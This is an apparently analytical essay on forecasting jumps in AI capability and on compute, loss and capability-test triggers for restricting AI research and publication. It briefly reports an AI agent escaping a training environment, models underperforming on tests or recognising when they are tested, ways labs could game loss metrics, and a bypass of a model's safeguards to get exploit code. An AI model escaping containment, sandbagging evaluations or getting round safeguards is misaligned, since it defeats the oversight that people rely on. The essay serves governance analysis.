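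The change looks much smaller when averaged over the whole period. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the internal model in November 2026, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.048 a year, roughly twice the old rate and a third of the new one. Anthropic's record, which Kaplan (2026) published on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives gw's account some further support. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, perhaps because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different text, so their figures are not directly comparable.

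Trends in measured ability have had similar bends. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that the best models' scores on Epoch AI's index began rising about twice as fast in 2024. That acceleration was OpenAI's and came with its reasoning models. Anthropic's own trend roughly doubled its pace only in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks why people should attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI-assisted research when it could have come from the technique OpenAI had used a year earlier, large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, someone watching OpenAI could have roughly predicted Anthropic's acceleration, because a jump is easier to foresee when another lab has already made it.

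A jump and a steeper slope can also occur together. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's models and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fitted the points well. A line whose jump and slope can both be adjusted will fit most short series, so the good fit is weak evidence for either a jump or a steeper slope.

Judging from OpenAI's record, catching up most likely accounts for a good part of the fall. The case for a lasting change is weaker until more models are released. METR had similarly limited evidence when it first noted that progress on long tasks might have sped up in 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons*, it had only six data points for the faster trend, which later models confirmed.

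A reviewer cannot always wait for that. Suppose the next model's loss is 0.05 below the trend. The model is 27 months ahead at the old rate, about four months ahead at the new rate, and about a year ahead at the average rate since GPT-4. A rule that restricts results at least six months ahead would cover the model at the old and average rates but not at the new one. The reviewer needs to choose a trend before measuring any jump, and in a year like 2026 that choice matters more than the measurement.

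### Three ways a forecast goes wrong

A forecast can miss a new algorithm, a new use for an old model, or the point at which steady improvement makes a model useful. The table shows when a reviewer with access to the lab's results could detect each of these.

| What the forecast missed | Before training | During training | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new algorithm or dataset | Partly, by testing it at several sizes | Yes, if the loss falls below the forecast | Yes |
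| A new use of an old model | Rarely | Only if the method involves further training, and then by testing abilities | Yes, by trying the method on existing models |
| A threshold in usefulness | Only on tasks that someone thought to measure | Often, by testing unfinished versions | Yes, though users may find it first |

Labs normally test a new algorithm on small models before using it in a large run, but these tests can understate the gain if the algorithm saves more compute in larger runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a method saves a factor of 1.1 in compute in a small run and a factor of 4 in one 100,000 times larger. If savings normally reach tenfold a year, the small run shows about half a month of progress and the large run shows about seven months. A reviewer could ask for results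 at several sizes and check whether the advantage grows with size. This will catch some of these methods, but not those whose advantage appears only beyond the largest test.

Reviewers would also have to ask about data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. Some algorithms help only in large runs, so these small experiments may understate what model design contributes. Still, a lab that asked its researchers only about new algorithms could miss most of the improvement.

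Once a large run starts, the reviewer has a second chance to spot a jump by watching the loss. If the loss falls well below the forecast and stays there, something is working better than the small tests suggested, and the lab can prepare before the run ends.

Pretraining loss does not help predict jumps that come from new uses of old models. Reinforcement learning turned models like GPT-4o into reasoning models like o3, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares the two. Their pretraining losses were about equal, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. That 22-point gap is large, since the best score in Epoch AI's data rose by about one point a month between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro in December. Kaplan, who calls loss an excellent research tool, stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

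Such gains have occurred more than once. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among open-weight reasoning models, scores at a given perplexity rise about half as fast as the best open-weight scores overall, with a 95% range from 35% to 75%. If the same holds for closed models, even a perfect forecast of loss would miss perhaps half of the progress. Ivanov doubts anyone can assume that it does.

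Reinforcement learning is still training, so a lab can test the model's abilities as it goes along. Other methods need no training run. Someone may greatly improve the performance of a model whose weights have been public for a year by finding a better way to prompt it, or by writing a program that lets it check its own work. Shah and colleagues worry most about discoveries made outside the lab that work through an ordinary interface, because users everywhere would suddenly have abilities that nobody had tested for safety. With a method like this, the jump comes when the paper is published. The researchers can measure the effect on existing models at little cost before then, so review before publication would work better than any forecast.

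The choice of test matters a good deal. Epoch AI looked for the acceleration that came with reasoning models and found it on three measures but not on a fourth. On the fourth, models had no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

**Thresholds in usefulness.** In January, Willison (2026) described GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 as incremental improvements that had crossed "an invisible capability line", after which many harder programming problems became possible. GPT-5.2's pretraining loss was still close to GPT-4's. In an interview summarised in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, Dubois, an OpenAI researcher, said progress felt sudden partly because the company had kept reducing the chance of an error at each step until the tools became practical.

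The thirty-token example shows how a reviewer might predict a jump. A lab that tracks success at each step can estimate when the whole task will become feasible, and can check the estimate on unfinished versions of the model. But it has to choose the task in advance, and people often discover what a model is good for by using it. Whether a model is useful for a task also depends on its price and on how much failure the user will tolerate. A programmer may give up on a tool that fails half the time, but an attacker with many targets would be happy with that success rate.

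Shah and colleagues recommend gradual deployment for this reason, because many users together will probably find abilities that the company missed. That advice conflicts with withholding a model, since unexpected abilities take longer to find when few people can use it. Giving it to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, recovers some of the benefit, but the partners will mostly look for what they were asked to look for. Anthropic could not have predicted how good that model would be at hacking even from a perfect forecast of its loss.

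## Compute, loss and capability tests as triggers for restriction

A rule about jumps needs a trigger, a measurable condition that starts a review or a restriction once a lab meets it. Governments and AI companies have used or proposed three kinds, based on training compute, loss and capability tests. They designed these triggers to decide matters such as which companies must assess a model's risks or when labs should stop training, not what researchers may publish.

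### Estimating training compute

A lab can estimate a language model's training compute before the run starts:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Predicting a token takes a model about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and processed 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Some newer models use only part of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count in the calculation.

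Suppose a lab trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training on 17 trillion tokens instead would take 13% more compute, or about 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is just over the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. If the exponent b in the scaling law is 0.1, the extra compute lowers the reducible part of the loss by about 1%, which users would be unlikely to notice. So a model can cross the threshold without any jump in ability.

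### What the legal thresholds require

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP could pose risks to society as a whole. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (including with adversarial tests), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model should be exempt, and the Commission can apply the same rules to models below the threshold.

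California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards it. Developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says this law and similar ones in New York and Illinois concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California may go further, as the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards.

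Neither threshold limits what a company may publish. A developer above California's threshold has to publish more than one below it, and a developer above the EU's can still release its weights. However, developers of free, open models are excused from some of the EU's paperwork, and they lose this exemption when they cross its threshold.

### For and against compute thresholds

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is the best available measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny. It is a single number that rises with a model's ability. The developer knows it early, and outsiders can check it against purchases of chips and cloud computing. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies, which cannot afford that much compute. But Heim and Koessler call compute an imperfect proxy for risk and would use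 it only as a first filter, to decide which models to test. The test results would then determine what precautions the developer must take.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, replied in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to base a threshold on. Hooker noted that Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, released about seven months earlier. By the formula above, Llama 3 8B used about a fifth as much compute (7 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 3.8 × 10²⁴). If regulators must use a threshold, Hooker recommends that it change as the field does, for example by covering a fixed percentage of each year's models, and that regulators combine compute with other measures of risk.

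Using the threshold only to decide which models must be tested partly addresses this, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to test it. But this doesn't help with a dangerous model below the threshold, because nobody is required to test it.

Specialised models are the clearest example. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein model, took only 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a hundred thousand times less than the EU threshold. A 2023 American executive order tried to address this with a lower reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That threshold would have covered the larger version of the DNA model Evo 2 (40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion letters, or about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP), but AlphaFold would still have fallen below it by a factor of a thousand.

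A fixed compute threshold also becomes less accurate over time. GPT-4 was probably the first model to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Pilz and colleagues. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, someone could train an equally capable model three years later with about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. If it falls tenfold a year, 10²² would be enough. Meanwhile, as budgets grow, more unremarkable models cross the threshold. False alarms and misses therefore both increase if the threshold stays fixed. No single change fixes both, because raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets through more small models that are capable.

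In December 2026, Anthropic gave Hooker's side its best evidence yet. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Most of these models would not be frontier models under California's definition, but Anthropic would still have duties under the law if it had trained even one model above that threshold.

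backslashN thought this was really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since a smaller, hidden cluster might be enough. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter, was less alarmed. The statement covers "most" models, so the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Nesov's illustration is that if Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and later methods are three times as efficient, a copy would still need 10²⁶. That is a fair reading of Anthropic's words, but it means that the monitoring works only until methods improve by another factor of three or so.

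### Training and thinking after pretraining

The formula for training compute covers pretraining, but most of the gains in OpenAI's models between 2023 and 2025 came from reinforcement learning. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* credits it for the reasoning abilities of o1, o3 and GPT-5. Laws can also count the compute used for reinforcement learning, as California's does, but that makes little difference until there is a lot of it. Suppose pretraining takes 10²⁵ FLOP and reinforcement learning takes 10²³. If the lab then does ten times as much reinforcement learning, the model may improve a great deal, but its total compute rises by only 9%. Another tenfold increase nearly doubles the total. A compute trigger would therefore detect only the later gains from a new kind of training.

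A training compute threshold doesn't count the compute a model uses to answer questions. In OpenAI's graphs for its first reasoning model, using about a hundred times more compute per answer raised scores on a mathematics competition from roughly 20% to 80%. Scores rose about half as much with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, so the same gain would have taken ten thousand times as much of that training. Anyone who can afford the computing can give a downloaded model more compute per answer. Whoever decides whether to release the weights should therefore test the model with a large amount of compute per answer, because its training compute doesn't show how capable it would be under those conditions.

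### Multiples of effective compute

In their early safety policies, companies promised to run new tests whenever "effective compute" had grown by some factor since the last tests, rather than at fixed thresholds. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a lab trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and the lab's older methods would have needed 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach the same performance, the model's effective compute is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

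The table converts the factors into months of normal progress, on the assumption that compute for the largest runs grows fourfold a year and that better methods add either a threefold or a tenfold gain each year.

| Policy | Factor that called for new tests | If methods add 3× a year | If methods add 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2 | 3.3 months | 2.3 months |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 | 6.7 months | 4.5 months |
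| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 | 8.7 months | 5.8 months |

A publication rule might use factors close to these, but the companies measured growth from their last tested model rather than from the trend. A lab that had tested nothing for a year would exceed all three factors just by keeping up with the field. Measuring from the last tested model makes sense for scheduling tests, since abilities also change during a year of steady progress, but using it to trigger restriction would cover nearly every new flagship model.

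Effective compute is also hard to measure. A lab has to infer it from a model's performance, usually its loss, which does not capture improvements from reinforcement learning. Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore also required new tests after every three months of improvements in fine-tuning.

OpenAI dropped its factor of two in April 2025. Its revised policy covers new frontier models before launch, as well as smaller updates that prove unexpectedly capable. Anthropic's October 2024 policy kept the factor of four but also called for a full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements to fine-tuning and similar methods. In February 2026 Anthropic reorganised its policy around regular public risk reports. The companies have generally moved from a number that anyone could check towards their own judgement of whether a model is notably more capable. A company using its judgement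 can take account of reinforcement learning and new tools, which a multiple of loss-based compute can't capture, but outsiders then can't tell whether the company skipped a test it should have run.

A different relative rule compares a model with what the public already has. A footnote in *Staged release*, a post about how labs should introduce new models, identifies models that are plausibly better at some misuse-related task than any already released. The post tentatively suggests that labs should at first offer such models without fine-tuning or powerful supporting software. For a rule about publication, released models are a better baseline than the lab's own last model, because the comparison measures what outsiders would gain. This rule would have covered Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It would also cover a model that is only slightly ahead on one task, so it still needs a minimum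 lead.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss and proposed that AI developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to the current monitoring method, which relies on reading a model's written reasoning.

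Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarises two principles. Limits on how far AI may exceed people can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a lab that wants to pass a limit must first show that it has enough safeguards. Altman and Brockman called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" but did not propose a first limit.

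A lab can forecast perplexity from small runs and monitor it throughout a large one, so it gives early warning. It also reflects better algorithms and data, which raw compute does not, and a METR staff member whom Mowshowitz quotes thought it much better than compute for this reason. A fixed perplexity limit also avoids the slow drip problem, because it applies whether a lab reaches it in one jump or in twenty small steps.

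Comparing loss across labs takes more work. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models cut text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 180. If one cuts the passage into 240 tokens and the other into 300, their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.60, so only the second falls below a limit of 0.70. Dividing by characters instead of tokens gives 0.18 for both. OpenAI staff said this kind of adjustment was easy. The arithmetic is easy, but labs would also have to measure loss on the same text and keep that text out of their training data.

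### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He used an in-house version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* to show the most important one, that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. The table gives the figures Faisal reports for OpenAI's models.

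| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The best score on Epoch AI's public index rose by about one point a month in 2025, so if the two scales are similar, o3 was about a year ahead of GPT-4.5. Anthropic's models show a smaller mismatch between loss and score. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

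Kaplan concluded that a model's loss usually shows the least it can do, but not the most. A low loss is therefore a good reason to examine a model, but a model with a high loss may also need examining. This is a serious problem if labs treat a loss threshold as permission to continue until they reach it. It matters less if the threshold only triggers a review, provided that something else can trigger one too.

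Kaplan also objects that a lab could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) explains that changes to training could raise the loss without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues note that a lab could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would assign a very low probability to every Z in the test. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a Z and each adds a loss of 20. The model's average loss would rise by 0.02, enough to hide almost a year of progress at OpenAI's pace before 2026, or less than two months at the current pace, which is about seven times faster.

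Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, but concedes that a lab could game it quite easily by sabotaging its score on a particular dataset. An auditor inside the company would probably notice sabotage as crude as a missing letter, but there are subtler methods. Trust in the score therefore depends on access to the training process.

A limit on pretraining might push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models unintended behaviour. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. This deserves weight because Anthropic knows its own training well, but it is also convenient for the company. Faisal's account suggests that Anthropic's recent progress has relied less on compute than outsiders assumed,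 and a limit on any one input favours the labs that depend on it least.

Kaplan would track loss alongside the finished model's general ability, its skill at evading monitors and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and would place outside auditors inside the labs. OpenAI had also written "perplexity and other measurements", so the two companies' proposals overlap. Larsen and colleagues judged a simple limit on perplexity good, but worse than other ways of slowing development. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, preferred one of these, a cap on compute, and worried that someone could steal the better algorithms that labs would keep accumulating under a perplexity limit.

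So far labs have slowed down for other reasons. According to Constantin, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September after an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks in November because it was concerned about AI improving itself. An incident can also trigger restriction, but the harm may already have happened.

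### METR's time horizon

A capability test measures what a model can do, which is closer to what people worry about than FLOP or loss. METR's time horizon is one of the few results that stay meaningful as models improve, because it has no maximum score. METR first has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the length of task, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. A common curve for this is:

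**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)**

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 27 hours and k is 1, the model succeeds at 90% of three-hour tasks, 50% of 27-hour tasks and 20% of 108-hour tasks. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, and the model may finish them much faster than a person would.

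The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. That makes it easy to express a lead in months:

**jump in months = 3.6 × log₂(model's horizon ÷ trend horizon)**

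A model six months ahead of the trend would have a time horizon about 3.2 times as long as the trend predicts. If the trend is at 27 hours, that is about 86 hours, or more than two working weeks. To confirm a horizon that long, testers need tasks of that length and people to do them. If three people at $100 an hour try each task, one 86-hour task costs about $26,000 before any model attempts it, and a good estimate needs dozens of tasks. In another 3.6 months the tasks would have to be twice as long. Time horizons have no upper limit in principle, but testers can only measure them up to the length their tasks allow. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, so human times are becoming less useful for comparison.

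The estimates are also uncertain. If a horizon could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the lead could be wrong by 3.6 months either way. A model that appears to be six months ahead might be anywhere from about two to ten months ahead.

Capability tests come late because there must first be a model to test. A lab can test unfinished versions, but many abilities become visible only after reinforcement learning, and testers then need weeks to learn how to get the best results from the model. Anthropic, for instance, withheld Mythos Preview before a hard enough public test of exploit-writing existed. A general measure can also hide a jump in a specialised ability. Performance on software tasks is a poor guide to a model's skill with biological viruses, so reviewers would need a separate test for that skill, beyond those combined in general indexes.

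Companies now want high scores on capability tests, and people worry that they train models on the test questions. If a high score triggered restriction and meant withholding a product, companies would instead be tempted to test less thoroughly, with poor instructions or too few attempts. Models might also underperform without anyone asking them to. In the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects newer models to become better at recognising when people are testing them.

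### How the triggers fail

The table sets the triggers side by side, using cases from this section and from the tests of Mythos Preview.

| Trigger | Earliest warning | Easiest way to avoid it | False alarm | Missed jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before the run | Use better data or methods to stay below the line | The model trained on 17 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion | AlphaFold |
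| Pretraining loss | Before the run as a forecast, during it as a measurement | Make the model worse at predicting text that nobody needs | GPT-4.5, compared with o3 | o3 |
| Capability tests | Late in training | Test with little effort | A 75% lead in simulated theft that was worth under three weeks of progress | Mythos Preview's exploit-writing, before a hard enough test existed |

The measures that give the best warning are the least informative about danger, so Heim and Koessler would use compute only to choose models for testing. Adding loss would improve this filter, since a large model whose loss is close to the forecast needs less urgent attention than one whose loss is well below it. To pick out o3, the filter would also have needed a third condition, such as a large increase in reinforcement learning. Any restriction should then depend on the test results, and the lab should keep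 the weights private until they arrive. A few weeks' delay for testing harms a lab much less than a wrongly imposed six-month restriction.

### Triggers for papers

All of these triggers require a new model to measure. The compute trigger fails completely when a paper describes a method and includes only a small demonstration. Google's 2017 paper on the design behind today's language models reported about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for its largest model, over 400,000 times less than the EU threshold. The trigger works even less well for a paper on rebuilding an existing model with less compute, because the better the method is, the further the new model falls below the threshold.

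Loss can work for papers if the reviewer compares two methods at the same compute. If a new method lowers the removable part of the loss, which more compute would also reduce, the equivalent increase in compute is:

**compute factor = (old removable loss ÷ new removable loss)^(1 ÷ b)**

Suppose the new method reduces the removable loss from 0.40 to 0.36. With b at 0.1, this is equivalent to using 2.9 times the compute, or to about five and a half months of progress if methods normally improve tenfold a year. With b at 0.15, it is equivalent to only twice the compute, or less than four months. A small difference in b can put the same paper on either side of a five-month threshold, and the reviewer also has to guess how much of the loss is removable. Results at several sizes would let the reviewer estimate both b and the removable loss, and would show whether the advantage grows with scale.

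Capability tests suit papers about ways of using existing models, such as chain-of-thought prompting. This method involves no training, so it doesn't change a model's training compute or loss, but the authors can spend an afternoon testing a public model with and without it and report the difference. If the method raises the score of a model that anyone can download from 10% to 50% on a test of hacking, every reader can get that improvement the day the paper is published.

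Some papers have no model, loss or test score, so they would not set off any of the triggers. Examples are a theoretical argument that a certain kind of training should work and a negative result that saves rivals a year of failed experiments. Announcing a result can also help rivals more than the details do, as happened with GPT-3. In these cases, a reviewer has to judge what readers would do with the information.

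## Who decides, and what secrecy does to oversight

A trigger can select a result for review, but people have to decide what happens to it. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, law professor Crootof (2019) asks who those people should be. The candidates include the research team, its institution, an independent board, a government and an international organisation. Crootof suspects that different kinds of harm may need different decision-makers.

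| Decider | What it knows | What it gains from secrecy | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The method in detail, but often little about attackers | Little, since careers depend on publishing | Only the author's own silence |
| Laboratory | Unpublished test results and its own plans | A lead over rivals, and less scrutiny | Staff contracts and access to its models |
| Conference or journal | The submitted paper | Almost nothing | Rejection, though authors can post the paper elsewhere |
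| Shared body | Whatever laboratories choose to show it | Little, unless its members work for them | Usually nothing beyond its reputation |
| Government | Secret intelligence and tests of unreleased models | Sole use of a discovery, for spying or defence | Orders to companies within its reach |

Conferences have little reason to favour secrecy, but they usually act too late to restrict publication. Machine learning researchers often post a paper online before any reviewer sees it, so a conference that rejects the paper can deny it prestige but can't keep it private.

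A government can compare laboratories with one another, which no laboratory can do. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations of models, including some that were still unreleased. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to give it early access, according to Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). But governments have interests of their own. The National Security Agency both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, so it might want to keep a flaw secret for longer than the public would.

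A shared body can offer a judgement that readers trust more than the laboratory's own. In November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods that engineers are adopting because it should resist quantum computers. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, recounts that the company first showed the work privately to several cryptographers. When the findings came out, a new panel of experts, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, explained that the attack would need more computation than known attacks. Readers could see the mathematics and an independent view of its importance. But the panel also fed the rumours it was supposed to calm, because its website had appeared just before the findings, promising a statement, and people took its existence as a sign of catastrophe.

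### The unilateralist's curse

If several groups have the same dangerous result, the public gets it as soon as one of them publishes. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. In their example, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. The most optimistic scientist decides for everybody, even though none of them is selfish and each estimates the risk honestly.

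Suppose that n groups have a result that is in fact dangerous, and that each wrongly judges it safe with probability p, independently of the others:

**chance that at least one group releases it = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

With five groups and p = 0.1, the chance is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten groups it is 65%. The obvious remedy is to make the groups decide together, but how well this works depends on the rule they use. The table assumes that each of five groups is right nine times in ten, whether the result is safe or dangerous.

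| Rule | A dangerous result gets out | A safe result stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group may release | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Giving every group a veto creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic group then decides. A majority vote makes both mistakes rare, but only if the groups err independently. If all five rely on the same misleading test, they will all be wrong one time in ten under any of these rules.

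Bostrom and colleagues also discuss what a group can do without a vote. It can share its evidence with other groups before acting, or defer to them even though it disagrees, much as Connor Leahy did with his copy of GPT-2. It can also treat the others' restraint as evidence. Suppose a result is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. One group judges it safe, but four others have examined it and decided to withhold it. If each group is right 90% of the time, there is a more than 99% chance that the result is dangerous, and the optimistic group should withhold it too.

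This reasoning fails if the other four groups never publish anything, because their silence is then no evidence of danger. The result is still 90% likely to be safe. Commercial secrecy makes the curse worse because it hides the warnings that cautious groups would otherwise give one another. A laboratory can avoid this by announcing that it is withholding something for safety reasons, but the announcement may help rivals.

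### Defectors

Voting and deference work in groups whose members want the best outcome for everyone. But a researcher may agree that a result is dangerous and still publish it for personal gain.

Suppose five laboratories agree to withhold a result. If one releases it, all five lose 6 units each through lost public trust and stricter regulation, but the one that published gains 10 in customers and recruits. Together they lose 20, while the one that published comes out 4 ahead. A penalty of more than 4 would deter a laboratory that trusts the others to keep the agreement. If it expects another to publish soon anyway, it will lose the 6 whatever it does, so distrust alone raises the penalty needed to more than 10.

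Governments and funders can impose some penalties. Crootof suggests making organisations liable for harm, and giving grants and government contracts only to researchers who assess their risks thoroughly. These measures mostly affect people in one country. A restriction can also increase the reward for getting round it, because a foreign company can advertise that it is free from it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, launched a system that switches between publicly available models. Sakana advertised it as free from the risk of export controls and claimed that it performed about as well as Mythos. The system still relies on models that other companies choose to offer, so it doesn't show that Sakana could manage without them.

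### Safety or trade secrecy

Outsiders often can't tell whether a laboratory is withholding a result for safety or for profit. Crootof calls this the pretext problem, because a company can exaggerate a danger to justify secrecy it wants for other reasons.

The rule for choosing which papers to withhold sometimes reveals the motive. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers. It held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and some former researchers said it was reluctant to publish work that could help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. The company replied that its teams could still publish and contribute to the field. A safety rule for jumps might impose roughly the same delay. But an unflattering comparison between two chatbots endangers nobody, and a paper's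 strategic value to Google is a poor measure of its danger to the public.

Outside evaluators could help separate the two motives if companies let them publish what they find. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators' main findings should reach the public without edits by the company, and OpenAI soon took a similar position. Yet Reuters reported in October, citing two people who knew about the talks, that both companies still wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October. According to Stan's summary of the report, the companies worried most that evaluators working inside a laboratory might take its secrets to a rival. Ideas under discussion included having laboratory staff watch these evaluators and barring the evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

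Anthropic told Reuters that its existing evaluators choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It keeps the right to approve reports by new firms until those firms know its models better. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It normally cuts confidential details, and evaluators may tell readers if the cuts were large.

The worry about leaks is reasonable, because someone who watches a training run will see things that a competitor would pay for. But a company with the right to approve a report controls its conclusions as well as its secrets, and a new evaluation firm that hopes for more work has the most reason to please the company. OpenAI's arrangement is better for readers, at least if the evaluator decides which cuts count as large. Reuters saw a looser contract, already used by some laboratories, that lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's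 consent.

A company's other conduct can help show whether it is restricting publication for safety or for profit. If it is worried about safety, it should be willing to share a withheld model with defenders at competing companies, as Anthropic did when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to Google (though Google is also an investor in Anthropic). It should also be able to say what would end the restriction, and still publish findings that embarrass it. A company that does all this may also profit from secrecy, but the danger can be real even if its motives are mixed.

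### The orders of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government began to decide who could use particular models. On 12 June, ten days after President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary testing before release, the government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone in response, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company said the government's concern did not justify the ban.

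Part of that concern came from Amazon, Anthropic's main supplier of cloud computing. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that Amazon had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards so that the model would write short programs demonstrating that a security flaw is real. Attackers can build on such programs, and defenders use them to understand and fix the flaw. Katie Moussouris, who heads a security company, saw Amazon's findings and said that the prompts were designed to support defensive work. She added that any fix to the safeguards would make the model less useful to defenders.

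Nearly 150 security experts and executives eventually signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban. They wrote that Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws and that Chinese models were only months behind. They also complained that the ban had taken the best models away from defenders. That complaint is hard to reconcile with their other claims, because defenders lose little if other models are nearly as good. Many signers also worked for companies that use such models.

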